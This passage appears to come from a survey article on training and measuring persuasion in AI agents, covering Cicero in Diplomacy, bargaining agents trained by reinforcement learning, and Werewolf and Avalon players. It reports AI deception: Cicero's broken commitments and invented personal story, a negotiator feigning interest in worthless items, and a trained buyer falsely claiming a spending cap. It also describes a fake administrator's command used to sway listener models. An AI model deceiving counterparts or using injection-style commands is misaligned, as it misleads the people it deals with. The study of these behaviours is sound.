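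To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation and compared these with their final orders. For Cicero, they took the earlier plans from its records. A program trained on annotated Diplomacy messages identified the moves players had suggested to each other. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. In a check against human judgement, 81% of the cases the program flagged were correct, and it found 72% of the real ones.

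The same program looked for *broken commitments*, where a player promised a move and then didn't make it. It was less reliable at detecting these, as only 51% of the cases it flagged were real.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
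| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

The best evidence that Cicero won through planning is that people lost most of the games even though their attempts to persuade other people were about twice as likely to succeed as Cicero's. Both sides tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages per player (about 205 to 107), so the total amount of persuasion differed less than the success rates.

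Cicero's success rate might have been higher if its opponents had thought it was human. Unlike Cicero's opponents in Meta's league, these players knew that some of the others were machines, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They were poor at detecting real lies, catching only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. The success rate also covers only specific moves in the current turn, so it doesn't capture the slower process of gaining an ally's trust.

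Cicero probably still gained from its messages because they let it arrange joint moves, which requires clarity and a good plan more than eloquence. In Meta's league, players' units supported each other more effectively after Cicero had negotiated than they would have under the plans it had made beforehand, though pairs of people coordinated better. How much Cicero gained is unknown, because nobody has compared silent and talking versions of it in games with people.

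### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". By design, its messages reflected the orders it planned to give at the time. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, called it "designed to never intentionally backstab", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its plans after making an agreement but didn't lie on purpose. The team added that the best human players rarely lie either, because lying destroys trust.

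Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagree. They found what they call premeditated deception, betrayal and "bald-faced lies" in records of Cicero's games. In their first example, they say Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. In the second, it agreed not to attack Russia, attacked anyway and then offered a justification. In the third, it explained an absence with a story about a girlfriend.

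Cicero could send such messages without planning to deceive. Its planner chose intents only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people produced the orders Cicero discussed for later turns, so a promise about next year could sound sincere without being part of any plan. The filter that checked messages against Cicero's intended orders also caught only 65% of the mismatches in a small test.

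The story about a girlfriend also came from imitating human players, who often chat about their lives. The supplement lists invented personal details among the language model's known faults. Meta blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce them, but some evidently still got through. The story was therefore an accident of training, but it still gave any player who believed it a false reason to think that Cicero was human.

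The two sides partly use different definitions of deception. Meta's defence is about what Cicero intended. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Their few examples show that Cicero could mislead people, but not how often it did. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, but their program couldn't detect some kinds of deception, such as agreeing to an alliance with no intention of honouring it.

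Cicero's way of scoring messages favoured concealment. The program scored its eight drafts by whether they would lead the recipient to act in ways that suited Cicero's planned orders. If Cicero was about to attack, a friendly message would usually score better than a frank one. The filter rewarded keeping the recipient unaware, though it didn't reward false statements as such. Some of this concealment counts as manipulation, even if every sentence is true.

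Value estimates can also protect people from deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a value model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, since a successful deception helps the proposer at the recipient's expense.

### Planning without talk, and talk without a planner

Later research has developed Cicero's planning and dialogue separately. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so it doesn't have to compare whole combinations of orders. It learned from games played by an older agent, with values calculated by a piKL search. Training moved its choices towards the piKL policy, so it learned in advance much of what Cicero calculates during a game.

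In matches among several agents that did not search during play, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DipLLM also won more than its share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. Against six copies of the older agent, DipLLM scored 29.4%, but a version that chose all its orders in one step scored 0.8%. A language model can evidently learn to plan well at Diplomacy, but these games did not test its ability to persuade.

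*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play Diplomacy and exchange messages with other players, without special training or a separate planner. The software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Models that people rate more highly as chatbots generally did better (a correlation of 0.65).

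Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages. In those games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a statistically significant lead. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would mean that diplomacy lowered its score. But the difference between the two leads, about 2.5 points, is well within the margin of error.

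Changing the instructions about moves had a much larger effect. Untrained models often waste turns by ordering units to stay put. When Duffy and colleagues forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. A model's score in this test can therefore depend heavily on a tactical habit that has little to do with persuasion.

Duffy and colleagues measured persuasion in a separate experiment. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations. The researchers told the model which method to use and repeated each test 20 times. Lies and sincere apologies worked considerably better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models.

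The most effective method was a fake administrator's command telling the other player to obey. It succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, but it exploits a weakness of language models and wouldn't work on most people. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all the listeners, so the other results may also reflect its particular weaknesses. An attempt counted as a success if the listener stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, regardless of what it did on the board afterwards.

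The models also broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises, in eight games each. These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's, which count broken commitments as a share of all messages. They also don't show how much the models meant to deceive. Promises of support were among those broken most often, 66–76% of the time, but untrained models often get support orders wrong. A model that tried to give support but wrote an invalid order would count as breaking its promise.

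### Which messages go with winning?

Games between people offer another way to study what negotiation contributes. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 of these games. They then compared each player's tactics in a game year with the number of supply centres the player gained or lost that year.

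| Tactic | What it includes | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game moves | plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | building trust and understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | news about other players' moves | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | speculation and reasons for moves | 0.18 |
| Apologies | regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliments | praise for the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
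| Reassurance | support about the recipient's position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | opinions and feelings | 0.13 |

All eight tactics correlated with gaining centres, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. Models using all the tactics predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Talk about moves was the most useful predictor, followed by rapport. This fits with Cicero's success, since concrete proposals depend on a good plan more than other messages do.

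Players who eventually won also used more of these tactics than those who lost, even when they held the same number of centres. But they may have negotiated more because they were already likely to win, so this doesn't show that negotiating more helps people win. A player with reliable allies has more joint moves to discuss and more reason to be friendly. Other players may also write more to someone who is obviously going to do well, and that player then sends more replies.

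Li and colleagues then had three language models write replies at 1,000 points in these human games. Most consistently, the models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. After the researchers retrained them on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining centres, the models' mix of tactics became somewhat more human. The retrained models didn't play full games, so it's unknown whether negotiating more like successful people would help them win.

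## What do models learn when they are trained to bargain?

Haggling is more like a game than most conversations are, and training models on its results produces tougher bargainers. They aren't necessarily more persuasive, because a buyer who starts with a low offer, raises it slowly and is willing to leave will often pay less, whatever else they say.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In one of the earliest experiments, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook designed a bargaining game that later studies have reused. (Mike Lewis later worked on Cicero.) Two players see the same five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls, and must agree who gets what. Each player has private point values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each of them. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both get everything they want. If they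 fail to agree, both score zero.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The network wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so they tried two methods from game-playing AI. One was reinforcement learning, in which the network bargained with a fixed copy of the imitation model and learned from its final score. They kept the copy fixed because the language drifted when they trained both sides.

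The other method was an early use of search in dialogue. Before each message, the program wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average score. It searched only over the next message, whereas GDP-Zero, six years later, built a tree to search over later messages too. Lewis and colleagues cited AlphaGo as a precedent and suggested Monte Carlo tree search as an extension.

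| Program | Points against the imitation model (program vs. partner) | Points against people (program vs. person) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Simulated continuations | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program that combined reinforcement learning with simulated continuations outscored the people it played, but its average score against them was no higher than the imitation program's (4.6 points versus 4.7). It averaged 8.0 points on the deals it closed, compared with the imitation program's 6.2, but 43% of its negotiations failed, which cancelled that advantage. Only simulated continuations without reinforcement learning raised the average score against people, by half a point. The same method had gained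 almost two points against the imitation program.

The trained programs tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model usually gave in, but people often preferred getting nothing to accepting. The programs also learned to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. These phrases usually came at the end of the human negotiations, so the programs apparently used them as a cue for their partners to stop arguing.

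Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where a program showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave it up as a "compromise". In one negotiation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The program began by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the program scored 10 points to the person's 6.

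The researchers call this learned deception, since nobody had programmed it. But a simple habit of asking for nearly everything at first would look the same. Either way, the demand for the books was misleading, and it made giving them up look like a concession. The program created this impression mainly through what it asked for, with hardly any argument.

### Choosing the offer separately from the words

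*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* describes a three-part program that haggles over Craigslist items. A parser turns the other side's message into a dialogue act. A manager picks the program's next act, including any price. A generator then finds a suitable sentence from human negotiations and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. The manager's reward is 1 for a deal at the program's own target price, 0 for a deal halfway between the two sides' targets, and −1 for no deal.

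The researchers tested several versions on online workers, who also rated how reasonable and human each version's behaviour was. The average that includes failures can be calculated from the two columns before it in the table, counting each failure as −1.

| Bargainer | Average reward on deals reached | Deals reached | Average reward including failures | Human-like (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
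| Person | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 | 4.3 |
| Manager that imitates people | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 | 3.3 |
| Manager that splits the difference | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 | 3.6 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 | 2.8 |
| Single network trained by reinforcement, no separate manager | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 | 1.7 |

The manager trained by reinforcement learning did far worse with people, on the measure it was trained on, than the manager trained to imitate them. It had learned to state a price and refuse to change it, because its simulated partner often agreed after a few turns. A hand-written rule for splitting the difference did better.

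The three managers all used the same generator, so the large differences between them came mainly from the acts and prices they chose rather than from phrasing. The single network could have learned better phrasing, but three sentences made up 82% of everything it wrote. As a buyer, it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Bargaining with its simulated partner evidently required little eloquence.

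### A buyer trained on Amazon prices

Those programs were tiny by current standards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters, Qwen3-30B, to buy products listed on Amazon. (This is a different team from the ones behind PROBE-RPO and SPIRAL.) A fixed copy of the same model played the seller. The buyer has a secret budget *B* and the seller has a secret cost *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

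*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

Suppose the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and the price is $35. The buyer has saved $15 of a possible $20, so the reward is 15/20 = 0.75. A price of $30 would earn 1 and a price of $50 would earn 0. If the budget is below the cost, every deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer should leave, because leaving without a deal earns 0. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, earns −1. The experimenters set the budget and the cost, so they knew exactly how good each price was.

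Each turn consists of private reasoning, a message and a formal action, such as an offer of $35. A negotiation lasts at most six rounds. In every training step, the buyer haggled eight times over each of 64 products, and GRPO compared the eight attempts for each product. Training ran for 60 steps, or about 31,000 negotiations. The software stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes.

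Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases:

- **Steps 0 to 12:** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and it saved more on each deal.
- **Steps 12 to 20:** Its openings became so low that the seller often walked away. Negotiations dragged on, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point.
- **Steps 20 to 30:** The buyer raised its openings slightly, and deals recovered.
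- **Steps 30 to 60:** Its openings fell again, but this time about 90% of the negotiations still ended in a deal.

They attribute the last phase to persuasion, arguing that the buyer had learned to keep the seller engaged and persuade it to lower its price over more turns. But the evidence about length is mixed. In their main account, they report that negotiations got longer in this phase, while in the appendix they report that, where a deal was possible, negotiations settled at a shorter length than during the deadlock.

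On 128 products that it had not seen in training, the trained buyer earned 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training. Much larger models earned less, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.402, Kimi-K2-Thinking at 0.342 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.324. The researchers also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4 as the seller, and against the original seller with instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer.

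| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's reward as buyer | GPT-5.4's deals as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.766 | 92% | 0.402 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% | 0.182 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.380 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.126 or 0.227 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | −0.001 or 0.026 | 7% |

The paper gives two different rewards for GPT-5.4 as a buyer against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer is ahead of both. The trained buyer also had not been trained against GPT-5.4, so its result with GPT-5.4 as the seller shows that it had learned more than the quirks of a single seller. It reached fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but saved much more on each.

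The results of these comparisons depend as much on how the untrained models bargained as on how the trained one did. All of them were told to get the lowest price they could, but none were advised to open very low and concede slowly. It's unknown how much of the gap a sentence of such advice would close.

Two negotiations over a bottle of cologne, one before training and one after, show what changed. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer replied with $56, calling that its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer spent its whole budget. After training, the buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller said it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher."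 They agreed on $30, which gave the buyer a reward of about 0.79.

The buyer could in fact have gone $26 higher, but its reward took no account of lies.

### Four sizes of seller

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers instead of buyers, using contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as the price, one side's gain was the other's loss, but other terms mattered more to one side than the other, so both could benefit from a trade. In a car sale, for example, one seller agreed to drop the price to $40,000 if the buyer took a service plan and accessories.

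The sellers were four versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. A seller's score for a deal runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a seller that fails to reach a deal loses 0.3. The buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in training, and GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in the tests. Every version of the seller went through the same 1,152 test negotiations, one for each combination of 64 sets of private preferences, nine kinds of deal and two buyers.

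The *learning rate* sets how much each training step changes a model. The researchers first used one rate for all four model sizes, then tripled it in separate, shorter runs.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Score before training | Score at the shared rate | Score at the tripled rate | Negotiations in which the seller's first message named specific terms (before, shared rate, tripled rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
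| 2.3 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 | 0.4%, 1.6%, 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 | 4.4%, 4.4%, 20.7% |
| 12 | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 | 2.4%, 35.8%, 76.6% |
| 31 | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 | 26.0%, 75.4%, 99.7% |

When all the models were trained at the same rate, larger models gained more over their untrained versions, from +0.001 for the smallest, which could easily be chance, to +0.078 for the largest. The smallest model gained 0.037 when its rate was tripled, so it could learn. Tabacof and Joglekar draw no general law about size from these figures, because they trained each model only once at each rate and the two smaller models differ in design from the two larger ones.

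Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504 as sellers in the same negotiations. The trained 12-billion-parameter model scored much higher than both, but its untrained version already scored about the same as they did.

The most visible change was in the opening message. Untrained sellers usually began with small talk and named no terms. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion model almost always began with a detailed proposal covering about two-thirds of the contract. If the buyer had accepted these openings unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.757 on average, and the final deals scored only 0.135 less. Buyers therefore seem to have bargained mostly within the seller's first proposal. But detailed openings can't fully explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion model at the tripled rate gained most and opened with specific terms in only a fifth of its negotiations.

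Part of the gain came from the buyer. For the two larger models at the shared rate, the buyer's loss was about 90% of the seller's gain. At the tripled rate, it was only about half, so those sellers had also found better trades.

The researchers also trained the smallest model at ten times the shared rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, apparently more than at the tripled rate. The model gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but nothing against Claude Sonnet 5. Terra comes from the same family as the buyers in training, so the seller had probably learned what works on GPT models. But with only one test buyer from each family, the researchers can't rule out that the difference comes from a quirk of either buyer.

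This seller wrote very badly. Stray code appeared in 92% of its messages, more than half began with "I appreciate", and some contained unfilled blanks such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". It nevertheless averaged 0.582 on the deals it closed, up from 0.469 before training, so good writing can't have been what moved the buyers. It had also learned to open with specific terms 94% of the time.

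### Better offers or better persuasion?

Suppose a seller asks $70 and always settles halfway between that and the buyer's first offer. A buyer who opens at $50 pays $60, and a buyer who opens at $10 pays $40, whatever else they write. The second buyer pays less only because the opening offer was lower. A more persuasive buyer would get a lower price with the *same* offers, by giving reasons or making claims that change what the seller is willing to accept.

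The line isn't perfectly sharp, because an offer is also a message. An opening of $10 may lead a seller to think that the buyer has little money, just as the demand for worthless books misled the human partner in Lewis and colleagues' study. This effect, in which a first number pulls later ones towards it, is called *anchoring*. It uses communication to change what someone does, so it counts as persuasion in a broad sense. But it only works when there is something to haggle over, so a model that has learned only to open low would gain nothing in an argument about immigration or vaccines.

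The studies differ in how much of the gain comes from each source, but anchoring probably explains a good deal of it in both recent ones. The Amazon buyer first improved by lowering its opening offers, well before Liu and colleagues see any sign of persuasion. Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger sellers learned to propose a favourable contract immediately.

Patience and willingness to walk away mattered more in some settings than in others. In *Deal or No Deal?* and the Craigslist experiments, training taught programs to hold out until a simulated partner gave in, but people gave in less readily. The Amazon buyer was also willing to lose deals, since a quarter of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller failed. But neither quality can explain the 31-billion-parameter seller's gain at the tripled rate, because it closed every deal and took 7.3 turns on average, down from 10.3 before training.

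Some signs suggest that words helped the Amazon buyer. In its private reasoning during the cologne negotiation, the seller gave two reasons for accepting $30, that it was a reasonable profit and that the buyer had "capped" its offer. The false claim may therefore have worked, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice. The trained buyer also reached a deal with 40% of the unyielding sellers, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Low opening offers alone would be unlikely to persuade a seller who refuses nearly everything, so words may have helped here too, but the buyer may instead have timed its concessions better or accepted the seller's price at the end.

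In a follow-up by the same group, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that faces several buyers at once. It learned to probe them and close deals with the ones who valued the product most. The researchers attribute its gains partly to better persuasion, but this is another case where a seller can gain without persuading anyone, since it can charge more by finding a buyer who already values the product more.

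### Changing the words but not the offers

A direct test would have one model choose the prices and another write the messages. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the trained buyer and its untrained version could each do either job, giving four combinations. Training raised the reward from 0.013 to 0.766, but it changed both the prices and the words. If the trained buyer's prices earned a reward of 0.70 with the untrained model's words, the trained buyer's words would have added only about 0.07. If those prices earned 0.30, the words would have added about 0.47.

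For this to work, the program must set each price before the message is written, and the message must not change it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) already does this for the simulated opponent in its negotiation tests. The opponent's price is fixed first, and then a language model writes a conciliatory, firm or urgent message around it. A test of persuasion would apply the same rule to the trained bargainer and let its opponent react to the wording.

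Neither Liu and colleagues nor Tabacof and Joglekar ran such a test, though the latter name two related checks missing from their study. One would hold sellers to a fixed opening, and the other would add a scripted seller that names one offer and waits, to show how much of the score requires no skill.

Other studies come closer to training the words alone. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) trains a component called a Refiner to get the seller to lower its price or accept the buyer's bid. The training used 3,000 examples from simulated negotiations over the same Amazon products, and the buyer bargained significantly better with the Refiner. This would be evidence of persuasion only if the Refiner left the buyer's offers unchanged. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025), a model calls hotels to ask for lower prices. It receives a target price and an acceptable price in advance, so most of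 what it can still improve is its arguments.

The best evidence that wording alone matters comes from negotiations between people. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019) kept the first offer constant and changed only the tone. Tough messages drew better counter-offers than warm ones. In a field experiment, the researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, and the tough messages won larger discounts. In a laboratory experiment, pairs of people haggled over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid about 15% more, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). Only the first offers were identical, so some of that 15% may reflect later concessions.

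Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has faced accusations of data fraud over other work. Her three co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records the source of the data in Gino's joint papers, that she did not collect any of the data for this one. In 2023 they were planning an independent audit.

A change on eBay's German site gives a rough idea of what words add in a real market. In May 2016, eBay began to let people attach messages to their price offers on its desktop site but not in its mobile app. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compares the two and estimates that negotiations broke down 14% less often among those who sent messages. The benefit appeared only gradually, apparently because regular users had to learn what to write. People could also change their offers, so the 14% isn't the effect of words alone.

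A model trained only against other models may learn a tone that works poorly on people. The seller trained at ten times the shared rate learned to begin most of its messages with "I appreciate", and its score against GPT-5.6-Terra rose. In Jeong and colleagues' study, warm messages got worse prices from human sellers than tough ones did, and politeness was one of the main features that distinguished the two.

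## Do hidden-role games teach models to influence others?

A bargainer can get a better price by changing its offers, but a player in Werewolf, the *hidden-role game* that OMAR learned through self-play, has no offers to make. Each night the hidden werewolves remove a player, and each day the survivors talk and then vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the other players. To win votes, a villager who has spotted a werewolf must get other players to believe the accusation, and so must a werewolf who makes a false one. In Avalon, players propose teams for a series of missions and vote on each team, while a hidden evil minority tries to join the teams and make the missions fail. Talk matters in both games mainly because it changes what others believe, so they are closer to persuasion than haggling is.

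Players need two skills. *Social reading* is inferring each player's side from what they say and do. *Social influence* is changing how other players vote. Better reading alone can raise a model's win rate, since a villager who always votes for the right suspect helps the team without convincing anyone.

Early Werewolf agents mostly learned to choose actions, not to word messages. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) describes Deep Wolf, which chose its votes with a value network. Deep Wolf played about as well as average people as a villager but worse than them as a werewolf. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a language model proposed actions and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose among them.

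### Training on wins alone

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tried the simplest reward in six games. The model in training earned 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. It played one seat, and language models that did not learn played the others.

The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. Secret Hitler, in which elections and policies leave a public record, had the best results, averaging 0.61. The other three games (One Night Werewolf, Spyfall and Deception) averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 and showed little lasting improvement. This is the credit assignment problem again, made worse by the other players, because a villager can make an excellent accusation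 and still lose when everyone else votes badly.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on wins while keeping it in a single Avalon role, only the Assassin improved steadily. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, the Assassin can still win by correctly naming Merlin, a good player with secret information, so the reward depends heavily on one guess. The trained Assassin wrote less and less, often just agreeing briefly during the discussion, and saved its effort for the end. It had learned to win by reading the other players and hardly tried to influence them.

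Another study suggests that assertive models don't necessarily win more. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from compliant to persuasive, then had them play Werewolf in random roles. Models nearer the persuasive end won 40–51% of their games, while more compliant ones won 54–57%. However, each model played only 72 games, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the questionnaire measured how much models tend to assert themselves, not how well they persuade.

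### Rewarding reading and influence separately

Zhang and colleagues then trained the two skills one at a time. For reading, they showed a model part of a game and rewarded it for correctly naming the players' hidden sides. For influence, they used two tasks:

- **Vote steering:** The model plays the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins with the werewolf's team. It picks another player as a target and earns more when the others vote for that target and not for the werewolf.
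- **Team approval:** The model sees a proposed team in Avalon and writes one message before the vote. It earns more when the group approves or rejects the team as intended.

The table shows reading accuracy before and after training, though the Werewolf figures may be F1 scores for some or all of the models. The last two columns compare the first 20 training steps with the last 20.

| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Votes for the chosen target | Team votes that went as intended |
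|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 | +11.8 points | +21.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 | +3.2 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | 0.29 to 0.38 | +28.7 | +16.3 |

Models got better at telling good players from evil ones in every completed run, though they started out weak. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 58% at the first mission and 48% at the second, below the 60% it would get by calling everyone good in a five-player Avalon game with two evil players. After training, it scored 71% and 85%, so it had also learned to use the extra votes and results available by the second mission.

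The gains in vote steering varied much more, from 7 to 26 points across four separate runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The Minion also chooses its own target, so it could score better without influencing anyone, by picking someone the others already suspect. A better sign of influence is that the others also voted for the werewolf less often. The share of votes that spared the werewolf rose by 36.5 points with DeepSeek-7B and 12.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only about 3 points with each of the other models. Part of this rise may come from the Minion no longer giving its partner away by accident.

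In the team-approval task, the other players vote twice, once without the model's message and once after reading it, because the second vote alone wouldn't show whether they would have approved the team anyway. Suppose two of five players approve a team at first and four approve it afterwards. The players, their roles and the proposed team are the same both times, so the message probably caused the 40-percentage-point increase.

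Some votes would change even without a message, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days of Werewolf from saved points without altering any messages, and about 14% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. This randomness is present throughout training, so it can't easily explain a steady improvement. The gains in the table reflect only the final result of each team vote, but Zhang and colleagues report that the shift between the first and second votes also grew, which is more direct evidence that the messages had become more influential.

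### Training a whole side at once

Influence can do harm when the speaker has misread the game. For example, a villager who is good at rallying votes will hurt the team if the suspect is innocent. Zhang and colleagues tested this without training, by instructing models on the villagers' side to track their suspicions, to plan the effect of their messages, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither instruction, 30% when told only to track suspicions, 12% when told only to plan its influence, and 34% with both instructions. The other four models did slightly or clearly better with the influence instruction alone than with neither, so the drop may be specific to Qwen3-4B.

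The final experiment trained one model to play every role on one side of a full game. The model earned rewards for reading, for influence and for intermediate successes such as voting out a werewolf, but not for winning. Its win rate nevertheless rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. The trained villagers also played against werewolves controlled by each of nine models, winning between 72% of games (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B).

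These large gains are weak evidence that the model can persuade an independent listener. A villager's influence score depends on how often other players follow it in voting against a werewolf. Because one model played all the villagers, most of the players who could follow a villager were copies of it. The copies may have learned to coordinate, as they often do in self-play. The wins are also closely tied to the reward, since villagers win by voting out werewolves and could be rewarded for each one they voted out.

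The human evaluation did not test persuasion either, because nobody played with the trained model. Evaluators read records of complete nine-player games, including the villagers' private beliefs, and rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing which version of the model had played. The trained model averaged 2.70 for influence and coordination, compared with 1.54 for the untrained one. The difference in human-like play was smaller, 2.00 compared with 1.64, and could have been chance in a comparison of matched games.

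It's also unclear how many of these ratings came from people. The paper describes the evaluators as human participants but also mentions a "scalable evaluator" and an "evaluator model family", which suggests that a language model gave some of the ratings. If a model rated the 74 matched pairs of games, people gave only 30 of the 178 ratings.

### Rewarding the message itself

Two other methods reward each message for its immediate effect on listeners, much as PROBE-RPO does in persuasive dialogue. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a game based on Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote.

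After every message, the program prompts each living crewmate for the vote it would cast and records the probability the crewmate gives to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker's reward is 0.7. A separate part of the training rewards crewmates for identifying the imposter from what they have seen and heard, which teaches them to listen.

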